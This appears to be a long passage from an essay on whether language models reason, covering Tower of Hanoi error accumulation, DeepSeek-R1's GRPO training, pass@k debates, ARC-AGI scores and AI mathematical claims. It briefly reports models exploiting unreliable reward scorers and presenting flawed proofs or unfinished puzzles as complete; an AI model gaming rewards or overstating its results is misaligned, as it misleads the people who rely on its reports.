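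This accounts for much of Apple's result. With ten disks, the first mistake typically came around move 100, which suggests an error rate of about 1% per move. At that rate, a model would solve eight disks 8% of the time and ten disks practically never. But it would also fail with five disks about a quarter of the time, and Claude was nearly perfect there. Claude also sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks, after getting past move 100 with ten. If the error rate were constant, adding disks would not make the first mistake come earlier, so something about a bigger puzzle made each move harder. Song and colleagues describe a possible cause, which is that old information interferes with newer updates much more in language models than in people. A solver of this puzzle must keep replacing each disk's old position with its current one.

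Apple's researchers tested whether random token choice caused the failures by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable next token. Its accuracy collapsed at eight disks, where it had solved 18.2% of puzzles with the usual random choice, so randomness was not the cause. But the most probable token can also be wrong, and such errors accumulate in the same way.

Dziri and colleagues had already proved a version of this argument that allows for recovery. Let ε be the chance of an error at each step, and c the most that the chance of getting back to a right result after an error can be. The probability sₙ of being right after n steps then satisfies

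sₙ ≤ (1 − ε − c)sₙ₋₁ + c

As n grows, the upper limit on success approaches c/(c + ε). If recovery is a lucky accident, c is tiny and success becomes very unlikely. If a model recovered as often as it erred, the limit would be one half however long the task was. The conclusion that long reasoning is hopeless therefore assumes that models hardly ever catch their mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) notes that LeCun made a similar assumption in 2023. This assumption is less plausible for models that check their own work.

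Sinha and colleagues removed planning from the task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each five-letter word, then gave them one or more of the words each turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but when answering without reasoning first, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen and Gemma models tested, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

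The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the earlier part of the conversation to contain more or fewer wrong totals. The more mistakes a model's past answers contained, the more new ones it made. This was true of larger models too, but not of models that reasoned before answering. The effect of past mistakes cannot explain why Claude's first wrong move came earlier with 12 disks, unless mistakes in its preliminary reasoning had already misled it.

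The same arithmetic makes small improvements valuable. If p is the accuracy per step and s the required chance of success, the longest task a model can complete is about

H = ln s / ln p

With s at one half, an accuracy of 99% gives 69 steps, 99.9% gives 693 and 99.99% gives about 6,900. An improvement too small to notice on a short test can therefore let a model complete a task ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues connect this with a finding by the organisation METR that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete was doubling every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) later put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. But those systems can run their code and fix what fails, so their progress does not come only from making fewer mistakes.

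### A million moves without a mistake

If accumulated slips cause the collapse, catching each slip as it happens should prevent it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system asked a language model for one move at a time and gave it only the information needed for that move. It discarded answers with signs of error, such as the wrong format, and kept asking until one answer led every other by a set number of votes. Small models without extended reasoning were enough to complete all the moves without a mistake.

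If a model gives the right move with probability p and all its wrong answers agree, which is the worst case, the vote picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would almost certainly make a mistake within the first thousand moves if it answered only once per move. If it answered repeatedly for each move until one answer led by three votes, it would get all 1,048,575 moves right about a third of the time. With a lead of four votes, it would do so about 99% of the time. This calculation assumes that errors in the repeated answers are independent, which is why the system throws out suspicious answers.

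This result is strong evidence that models can make individual Tower of Hanoi moves reliably enough for a larger system to solve the puzzle. It is much weaker evidence that they can plan, because the researchers had already divided the task into steps and a program outside the model kept the process going.

### What the collapse says about reasoning

The Tower of Hanoi needs very little planning once a solver knows the rule for choosing which disk to move. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) uses a prompt that gives this rule in a few sentences. The position of the last 1 in the move number's binary form identifies the disk. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, with its last 1 in the third place from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Failure at move 100 is therefore better evidence of poor bookkeeping than of an inability to find a plan. Lawsen similarly argues that the number of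 moves measures a puzzle's length, not its difficulty. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) counts length as one of three properties that limit how well models learn such puzzles, along with the number of possible moves and how local each change is.

Bookkeeping is part of reasoning, because each step has to bear on the next and a solver who loses track of the disks can no longer connect them. The defence goes too far if it treats the two as separate. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes an attempt at seven disks by Qwen3-4B, a small model without extended reasoning. It made 22 correct moves and then moved a disk onto a smaller one. More illegal moves followed, and at move 63 of a puzzle that needs 127, its output stated that every disk had reached the right peg. A person with real disks would have seen the mistake at once, but the fairest human comparison would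 be someone dictating moves without a board, which none of these studies tried.

River Crossing and Blocksworld are better evidence about reasoning than the Tower of Hanoi. A small error rate per move cannot explain why models that made about 100 correct Tower of Hanoi moves failed at the fourth move of an 11-move River Crossing puzzle. Apple's researchers suggested that the models had seen fewer River Crossing solutions in training. A small error rate explains even less well why GPT-4 failed almost all disguised Blocksworld problems, whose plans had at most 16 steps. Both results fit the sceptics' account of those models, but a later or stronger model did far better on each puzzle.

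### The models of 2026

Comparable scores for the leading models of 2026 on these puzzles are hard to find. The closest recent figures come from Sinha and colleagues, who measured how many steps of their running-total task a model could complete in a single answer. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps without writing out its reasoning. The reasoning-trained DeepSeek-R1 completed more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, more than 2,100.

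GPT-5's figure corresponds to about one error in 3,000 steps. At that error rate, it would solve the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks about 70% of the time and with 12 disks about a quarter of the time. This estimate is rough because adding numbers is a different task and Apple's results suggest that the error rate rises with the number of disks. Still, given this estimate, it is unwise to cite a collapse at eight disks as a limit on current models. The number of disks hardly matters when a 2026 model can write and run code, since models from early 2025 could already write the program.

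Song and colleagues still report failures in their 2026 survey when a task demands more working memory than a model has. Disguised Blocksworld with fresh random strings, long plans and some impossible goals would reveal more about planning than another run of the Tower of Hanoi, because a model cannot pass the Blocksworld test by remembering a famous solution.

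## Models trained to reason: o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's o1 did much better than GPT-4 on disguised Blocksworld, which supports Hinton's forecast that reasoning would improve fast. It is weaker support for his argument that accurate prediction forces a network to understand, because OpenAI got these gains by adding a stage of training that rewards right answers instead of accurate prediction. The sceptics had a point about prediction if that stage taught the model to reason, but Hinton had a point if it only made an existing ability more dependable.

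### What OpenAI changed

GPT-4 could write out intermediate steps when a user asked for them. *Evaluation of OpenAI o1* (2024) contrasts this with o1, which writes a long chain of thought before every answer. Writing more gives the network more computation, because it runs once for each token, with everything written so far as input. The system as a whole therefore has a loop, even though signals within the network run in only one direction. This partly solves Hofstadter's puzzle about how such a network could think deeply.

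OpenAI also changed the training, but it published few details. According to *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI said it used reinforcement learning to train o1 to solve reasoning problems with a chain of thought. In reinforcement learning, a model is rewarded for successful attempts, and its weights are adjusted to make similar attempts more likely. Users of o1 could see the final answer and the number of tokens used to produce it, but not the chain of thought. Outsiders had to guess at the rest of the method. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025), for example, conjectured that o1 combined reward maximisation with some type of world model.

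In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model comparable to o1, with an account of how it was trained. The account, which later appeared in *Nature*, explained much of what had been unclear about training such models.

### DeepSeek's training loop

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. R1-Zero is the cleaner experiment because DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, which had so far learned only to predict text. DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions to copy at this stage. Each round of training had four steps.

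1. The model wrote 16 answers to the same question. It picked tokens at random, so the answers differed. A template told it to write its reasoning first and then a final answer.
2. A program scored each answer. In mathematics, an answer earned 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 if it did not. For programming problems, the program ran the model's code on test cases. There was also a reward for putting the reasoning between the right markers.
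3. The algorithm compared each answer's score with those of the other 15, which gave the answer's "advantage".
4. It adjusted the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable.

If rᵢ is the reward for answer i, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and standard deviation cover all 16 rewards. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right and the format rewards are all equal. The mean is then 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

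| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

The rarer correct answers are among the 16, the more each one changes the model, so a correct answer to an easy problem has hardly any effect. If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

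The update then raises the average over the 16 answers of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD

Here ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Making a good answer more probable raises the total only until ρᵢ reaches 1 + ε. This limit stops one batch of answers from changing the model too much. D measures how much the model differs from an earlier copy of itself, and β sets the size of the penalty for that difference.

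DeepSeek calls this algorithm group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. An older method, PPO, uses a second network to predict how well a half-written answer will turn out. That is hard when the model may later revise what it has written. GRPO avoids this problem by comparing finished answers. DeepSeek also chose not to use a neural network to score the reasoning, because models learn to exploit the weaknesses of such scorers. It left out mathematical proofs, which are hard to check automatically.

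### Longer answers, checking and backtracking

DeepSeek measured R1-Zero's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human contestant's score. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised accuracy to 86.7%.

R1-Zero also began to write hundreds and then thousands of tokens per problem. It checked its results, went back over earlier steps and tried other approaches, although the reward did not require any of this. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, accuracy and answer length both jumped, so some of the improvement came from allowing longer answers.

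The best-known example is what Guo and colleagues call an "aha moment". Partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version of the model wrote "wait" several times, wrote that this was an aha moment, and began re-evaluating its steps. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became more common in the model's reasoning.

Reinforcement learning probably didn't create this behaviour from nothing. DeepSeek acknowledges that its base model had seen a great deal of written reasoning, including web pages with answers by OpenAI's models. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found backtracking in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, a base model that had received no reinforcement learning. Asked how many of a town's 900 residents owned all four of certain items, the model first arrived at a negative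 number. It noted that a number of residents cannot be negative, started again, failed again, and reached the right answer, 73, on its third attempt. The researchers had picked this solution out of 2,048 samples, so the behaviour may have been rare.

R1's conversational style is even weaker evidence of understanding. R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English and was hard to read, so DeepSeek first trained R1 on thousands of examples that people and models had rewritten in a natural, conversational style. As a result, R1 uses "I" more often than R1-Zero. The new style added little to its mathematical performance, since R1 scored 79.8% on the same contest, only slightly more than R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues warn that the vivid style can create unwarranted trust, and that it mainly reflects DeepSeek's engineering and does not show human-like intelligence. Their warning is relevant to anyone who judges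 a model's understanding by talking to it, as Hinton did with GPT-4.

### Shift ciphers before and after

A year before o1 came out, McCoy's group tested language models and described behaviors that come from being trained to predict text. If reinforcement learning turned such a model into a reasoner, those behaviors should have faded. The group later ran some of the same tests on o1.

One test used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. "Well" becomes "Jryy" with a shift of 13 and "Iqxx" with a shift of 12. The decoding procedure is the same for both, but a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text, according to *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13. When the shift was 12, it answered,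 "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

The researchers had predicted such errors from how developers train language models. A system that learned to produce probable text should do better when the right answer is probable text, even if a fixed rule determines that answer. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. It reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it was not. It also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but made mistakes when the numbers were 7/5 and 31.

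McCoy and colleagues found in 2024 that o1-preview's accuracy on the same cipher test ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It did almost as well on the least probable answers as GPT-4 had done on the most probable. But its accuracy was no less dependent on how probable the answer was, with a gap of 45 percentage points between the two ends of the range, compared with 38 for GPT-4.

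The results were better for rare versions of common tasks. GPT-4 and other earlier models often did much worse on these than on the common versions, but o1-preview formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time. It used far more tokens for the second letters, though, and when the tasks were harder, its accuracy fell more on the rare versions. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", it sorted the words more accurately in alphabetical order than in reverse.

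Some dependence on probability is sensible, since a person decoding a message by hand also finds it easier to notice and fix a slip when the message is an ordinary sentence. This does not justify GPT-4's remark about the apocalypse, which hardly fits the cipher text. It might explain part of o1-preview's range, but nobody outside OpenAI could check because the chain of thought was hidden. McCoy and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that o1 was also trained extensively on next-word prediction, which would still influence the text it writes and perhaps its choice between lines of reasoning. In this respect, the new training added to the effects of next-word prediction rather than replacing them.

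### One attempt or 256

R1-Zero's rise on the AIME shows that it solved problems far more often, but does not show whether it could solve problems that its base model never could. Yue and colleagues tried to find out whether training adds this ability by giving base models and their trained versions many attempts at each problem. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the general term for the kind of training DeepSeek used.

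Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After training, it solves A on 90% of attempts but never solves B. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only A.

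A model could lose the ability to solve problem B in this way because it rarely gets the problem right. If it writes eight answers per problem, as in Yue and colleagues' own training runs, and each has a 2% chance of being right, all eight will be wrong about 85% of the time. Training then has no right answer to reinforce, while updates from other problems keep changing the weights and may make right answers to problem B even rarer.

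To estimate pass@k, researchers generate n answers, count the c right ones, and calculate how often a random choice of k answers would include at least one of them:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

With two right answers out of ten, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those and on 821 others.

| Training steps | One attempt, training problems | One attempt, new problems | 256 attempts, new problems |
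|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The base model solved 69.1% of the new problems when given 256 attempts at each, and training lowered this figure. From step 150 onward, the model improved by 16 points on its training problems but by only 3 on new ones.

In another comparison, the base model, given many attempts, solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024. A trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had missed. Yue and colleagues found that a base model assigned high probabilities to the solutions its trained version wrote, although they checked this on only two problems. They concluded that the training draws on reasoning the base model already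 has. Fine-tuning a small model on a stronger model's solutions did raise its score at every number of attempts, so small models can learn new reasoning from stronger ones.

One success in hundreds of attempts could be a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of getting any given problem right at least once. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems. They judged that the base model had reached the answer through at least one valid chain of thought on five of six AIME problems that it rarely solved.

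Even a careful reader can accept a flawed solution. The solution to the residents problem, which the paper reprints as correct, contains two arithmetic mistakes. The model added 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later wrote 805 instead of 905. It then subtracted one number from the other, so the errors cancelled out. The model had the right equation, so it wasn't guessing blindly, but a trained model that avoided both mistakes would have improved in a way that pass@k does not measure. The programming results are more convincing, because code that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess.

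Not every trained model lost range. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, apparently after 150 steps, all six models scored within about two points of the base model on new problems with 256 attempts at each. The model trained with Reinforce++ scored slightly higher than the base model on all three sets of problems. The range hardly changed early in training, and it declined with further practice on the same problems. Most of the models in the study had between 7 and 32 billion weights, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek's. Yue and colleagues left open whether more training could take a model past its base.

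### Replies and the position in 2026

Researchers at Nvidia tested that possibility in 2025 with ProRL, a much longer course of reinforcement learning on more varied tasks. They reported that the trained model found solutions the base model did not find even in many attempts.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer a different reply in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They accept that scores fall but dispute what this means. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256. More training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so stop it from solving other problems. In their run, between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, accuracy on one attempt rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while accuracy on 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. A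 model could therefore gain new abilities and still score lower overall if it loses more than it gains.

Chen and colleagues looked for such gains. During training, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but a larger number went from solved to unsolved. This is weak evidence by itself, because a model that solves a problem on 0.2% of attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. Some "unsolvable" problems would therefore be solved on a second test without any training. Their other experiment is stronger evidence. They updated the model only on problems for which all eight of its answers were wrong, and its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. Under DeepSeek's formula, the model would learn nothing from those problems, but if wrong answers receive a negative reward, it can presumably learn from failures alone by becoming less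 likely to repeat them.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests that the two sides have drawn the line between new and existing abilities in the wrong place, because sharpening existing skills is one way a system gains new ones. As with the Tower of Hanoi, a modest gain in accuracy per step can make a long problem solvable. If training raises a model's accuracy on each of 20 steps from 70% to 95%, its chance of solving the whole problem rises from about 0.08% to 36%, even though none of the steps is new.

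By February 2026, the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) described a consensus that the effect of training depends on the base model. Training makes success more frequent on problems the base model can already solve, and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability. The survey also cites a proof that algorithms of this family make no progress if the base model never produces a right answer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (July 2026) proposes a way to protect right answers that a base model gives only occasionally. Its method preserves the range of problems the model can solve but doesn't extend it. To extend that range, the paper suggests other means, such as search, tools and learning from stronger models.

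Research on how these models work internally has so far supported the modest interpretation. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) reports that this training changes which outputs a model produces but leaves its internal representations of arithmetic reasoning errors much as they were. The finding covers only one kind of representation. If it holds more widely, the training would have improved these models' performance more than it changed how they work internally.

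### How much credit prediction deserves

What o1 can do does not change GPT-4's record. At most, Yue and colleagues' results could support Hinton by suggesting that GPT-4 had more ability than a single answer revealed. Testing this would require GPT-4's base model, which OpenAI never released. DeepSeek's base model is a poor substitute because it came out at the end of 2024 and was trained on web pages that included answers from OpenAI's models.

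It is also unclear whether solving a problem once in 256 attempts, without knowing which answer is right, should count as being able to solve it. People normally take reasoning to include reliability and the ability to recognise a mistake, and the new training improved these most. GPT-4's scores on base-9 addition already supported Hinton's claim if he meant that it sometimes reasoned correctly, and o1's success does not support a stronger version of that claim.

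The sceptics were right that the 2023 models lacked something. Bengio's view holds up best, since he said GPT-4 had made some progress towards deliberate thought but that a gap remained. Marcus's complaint that the models were unreliable also looks stronger, because developers needed another kind of training to reduce the problem.

But most of R1-Zero's ability came from learning to predict text. A model that wrote random tokens would never produce a right answer to reward, so reinforcement learning needs a base model that can already solve some problems. DeepSeek trained its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. During reinforcement learning, R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers, which would total 2.4% of that amount even if every answer had reached the maximum length. So little practice, with only a score for feedback, probably could not have taught contest mathematics to a system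 that had learned only surface patterns in language. R1-Zero's skill also counts against LeCun's view that text is the wrong source to learn from, at least for mathematics, which requires little experience of the physical world.

Some critics have not changed their description of these systems. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that a model asked to think step by step imitates the way people write out their reasoning, which happens to accompany right answers in its training text. They add that language models generate candidate explanations without testing them, since they lack outside feedback. This was a fair description of models trained only to predict, but it overlooks the feedback that models like R1 received millions of times during training, which rewarded them for being right whether or not they sounded like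 a person reasoning. The criticism still applies when the model is in use, because the program that checked its answers during training is gone. Whether the text a model writes shows how it reaches its answer is a separate question.

Hinton expected reasoning in general to improve, but this method works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Guo and colleagues write that reliable rewards are hard to construct for tasks such as writing, and that a model trained against an unreliable reward may learn to exploit it. A model can therefore improve very quickly at contest problems without improving as fast on questions whose answers are hard to check.

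## Problems no model had seen: ARC-AGI, olympiads and research mathematics

Hinton forecast in October 2023 that such systems might well reason better than people in five years' time, but he did not say what kind of reasoning he meant, or whether he was comparing them with ordinary people or experts. Marcus set a clearer standard in his replies to the interview. He argued that an intelligent system must reason flexibly and reliably about things that are new to it, and he denied that the systems of the day could do this.

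Problems that appeared after a model's training, or that nobody had solved, test the first half of that standard. By late 2026, models had done far better on them than most sceptics expected. There is less evidence on reliability, and it is less favourable.

### Coloured grids and unexplained games

François Chollet, then at Google, published the first version of the ARC-AGI test in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one public task, the first grid of each pair has green lines on a black background, and in the second grid the areas enclosed by the lines are yellow. The solver then has to fill in every enclosed area in a larger tangle of lines, but not the places where a line has a gap. Every task has its own rule, so remembering other tasks is of limited use.

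ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs ARC-AGI, scores models on tasks that it keeps off the internet. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, an early version of o3, a model OpenAI trained to reason, scored 75.7% after training on some of the public tasks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% in 2026.

Version 2 of ARC-AGI came out in March 2025. It kept the same format but used harder rules, and a puzzle often combined several of them. Ordinary language models scored 0% and reasoning models scored a few per cent. Less than a year later, Google reported 84.6% for a version of Gemini 3 that reasons at length.

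ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes those two versions as tests of "passive" intelligence, because the solver sees all the evidence at the start. Version 3, from March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions. A player must work out what each action does and what counts as winning. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions it takes, so trying everything is a poor strategy.

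The foundation had about 500 members of the public play the games. Its human baseline for each level was the median number of actions among the people who completed it, which leaves out anyone who failed. The best model at launch scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached either 62.7% or 99.9% in September, depending on the set-up.

### Why one model got two scores

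ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the foundation's Standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and condenses the history when it gets too long to fit. Both set-ups use the same games and model.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
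|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the second set-up than with maximum effort in the first. Once it could keep its earlier work, thinking longer before each move barely improved its results. OpenAI had found the same weakness in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol completed all six levels of one game with both settings on, whereas no leading model had got past the first level in the official test.

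The headlines compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard set-up. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for one generation of models.

The Standard set-up is better for comparing companies' models, because they all work under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter is arguably more relevant to Hinton's forecast, because it is closer to the conditions of the human players, who remember what they were thinking a few moves ago. In that set-up, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games, and it now acknowledges that this did not happen.

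Astra's notes suggest that it did this by recording the rules of each game and the positions of objects in its own shorthand, as in "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". Earlier models lost track of this kind of bookkeeping in the Tower of Hanoi.

The games are still small, closed worlds in which the same action always has the same effect. Before any model came close to a perfect score, ARC Prize said that such a score would not prove general intelligence. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports complaints that the better set-up depends on software that OpenAI's rivals cannot use. That matters when ranking companies but has little bearing on whether a machine can outperform people.

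GPT-6.2 Astra is no longer the strongest model. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked it second in mid-November, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

### From 5% to a gold medal in four months

The reasoning-trained models of early 2025 did very well on the AIME, but AIME answers are graded only on the final number, which a model can get right with a bad argument. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) therefore tested models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. They began within hours of the problems' release, before the answers could get into training data.

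Each model attempted the six problems four times. Four judges marked the proofs, with two judges per problem and a maximum of seven points per proof. All four had been on a national olympiad team or in the final stage of selection for one. For most of the proofs, they did not know which model had written them. The researchers also asked language models to mark the proofs, using the same marking scheme and a correct solution.

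| Model | Human judges (out of 42) | o3-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original) | 2.0 | 19.3 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 19.3 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 |

Seven of the 11 models scored below 5%. Three of the four that did better came out after the problems were public, so contamination may have helped them. The fourth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not have that advantage and got about a quarter of the marks, nearly all of them on the two easiest problems.

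The models were good at algebra but bad at justifying their steps. They called crucial steps trivial, or checked a few small cases and assumed that the pattern would continue. Some errors looked like side effects of training that rewards a final answer, which teaches models to put one in a box. On a problem that asked for all values of a number k, Alibaba's QwQ worked out that every even number qualifies, but then gave only 2 as its boxed answer.

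People who fail an olympiad problem usually know it, but the models nearly always presented their proofs as complete. The marks o3-mini gave show that it could not recognise a bad proof even when it was given the solution. This supported the sceptics' view that these models had learned to produce answers without being able to judge an argument.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. The olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's proofs by the same criteria as students' proofs. OpenAI chose three former medallists to grade its proofs, which it published so that others could check them. The history page of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, also lists a gold-level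 result at the same olympiad for the company Harmonic and a silver-level one for ByteDance.

The two olympiads do not show how much any one model improved in four months, because the problems were different and both companies used unreleased models. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang made a better comparison by giving the international problems to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the public model that had scored 10.3 points on the American ones. They had it repeatedly check its proofs for errors and revise them, and by their own assessment it solved five of the six problems. The model could therefore often find a proof that it did not produce at the first attempt, which fits the evidence from repeated sampling that a single answer understates what a model can do.

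### Research problems with known answers

Olympiad problems are new but have short solutions that a teenager can find. FrontierMath, a collection by the research organisation Epoch AI, contains harder problems whose answers a program can check. Its top level, Tier 4, started in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model of that name had scored 98%. A model then solved the one problem that no AI system had yet solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared Tier 4 exhausted as a test.

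The two scores come from slightly different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch issued a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some of the early failures may therefore have been due to errors in the answer key, though that could not account for a rise from 5% to 98%. OpenAI also paid for the creation of FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems, so it is not an ideal test of OpenAI's models. Petrov and colleagues object that a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, both on FrontierMath and in other contests that mark only the answer.

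### Research problems without known answers

A correct proof of something nobody had proved cannot be explained by memorised solutions or a leaked answer key. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. Quanta Magazine called the result the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. Mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks.

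Many more announcements followed, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

| Result | Announced | What others have established |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample to Erdős's conjecture | May 2026 | Mathematicians accepted it and improved on it |
| Ten results by OpenAI | August | Experts found uncredited earlier ideas in two of them |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result | September | OpenAI supplied it in Lean, but its origins are in dispute |
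| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | October | Many have proofs in Lean, and others may contain errors |
| Riemann hypothesis, with Claude | November | Several independent programs confirmed the proof |

In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions or substantial progress on ten long-standing problems. OpenAI at first said that nobody had made progress on them for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Building on others' ideas is normal in mathematics and does not make the proofs wrong, but it means the model had less left to work out than OpenAI had suggested.

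A similar question arises about the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the standard equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts that, hours before OpenAI announced a solution in September, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster described his own progress with Levent Alpöge, which built on a programme by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. A proof in Lean can show that a theorem is true but not whose ideas went into it, and rumours about where OpenAI's proof came from had been circulating among mathematicians. *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the company denied all the allegations.

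The 722 manuscripts are the hardest to judge. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, grouped into 372 families, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. These numbers do not give a success rate, because several papers may concern one problem and OpenAI chose which to publish. Still, the model seems to have failed, or found nothing worth publishing, on most of the problems.

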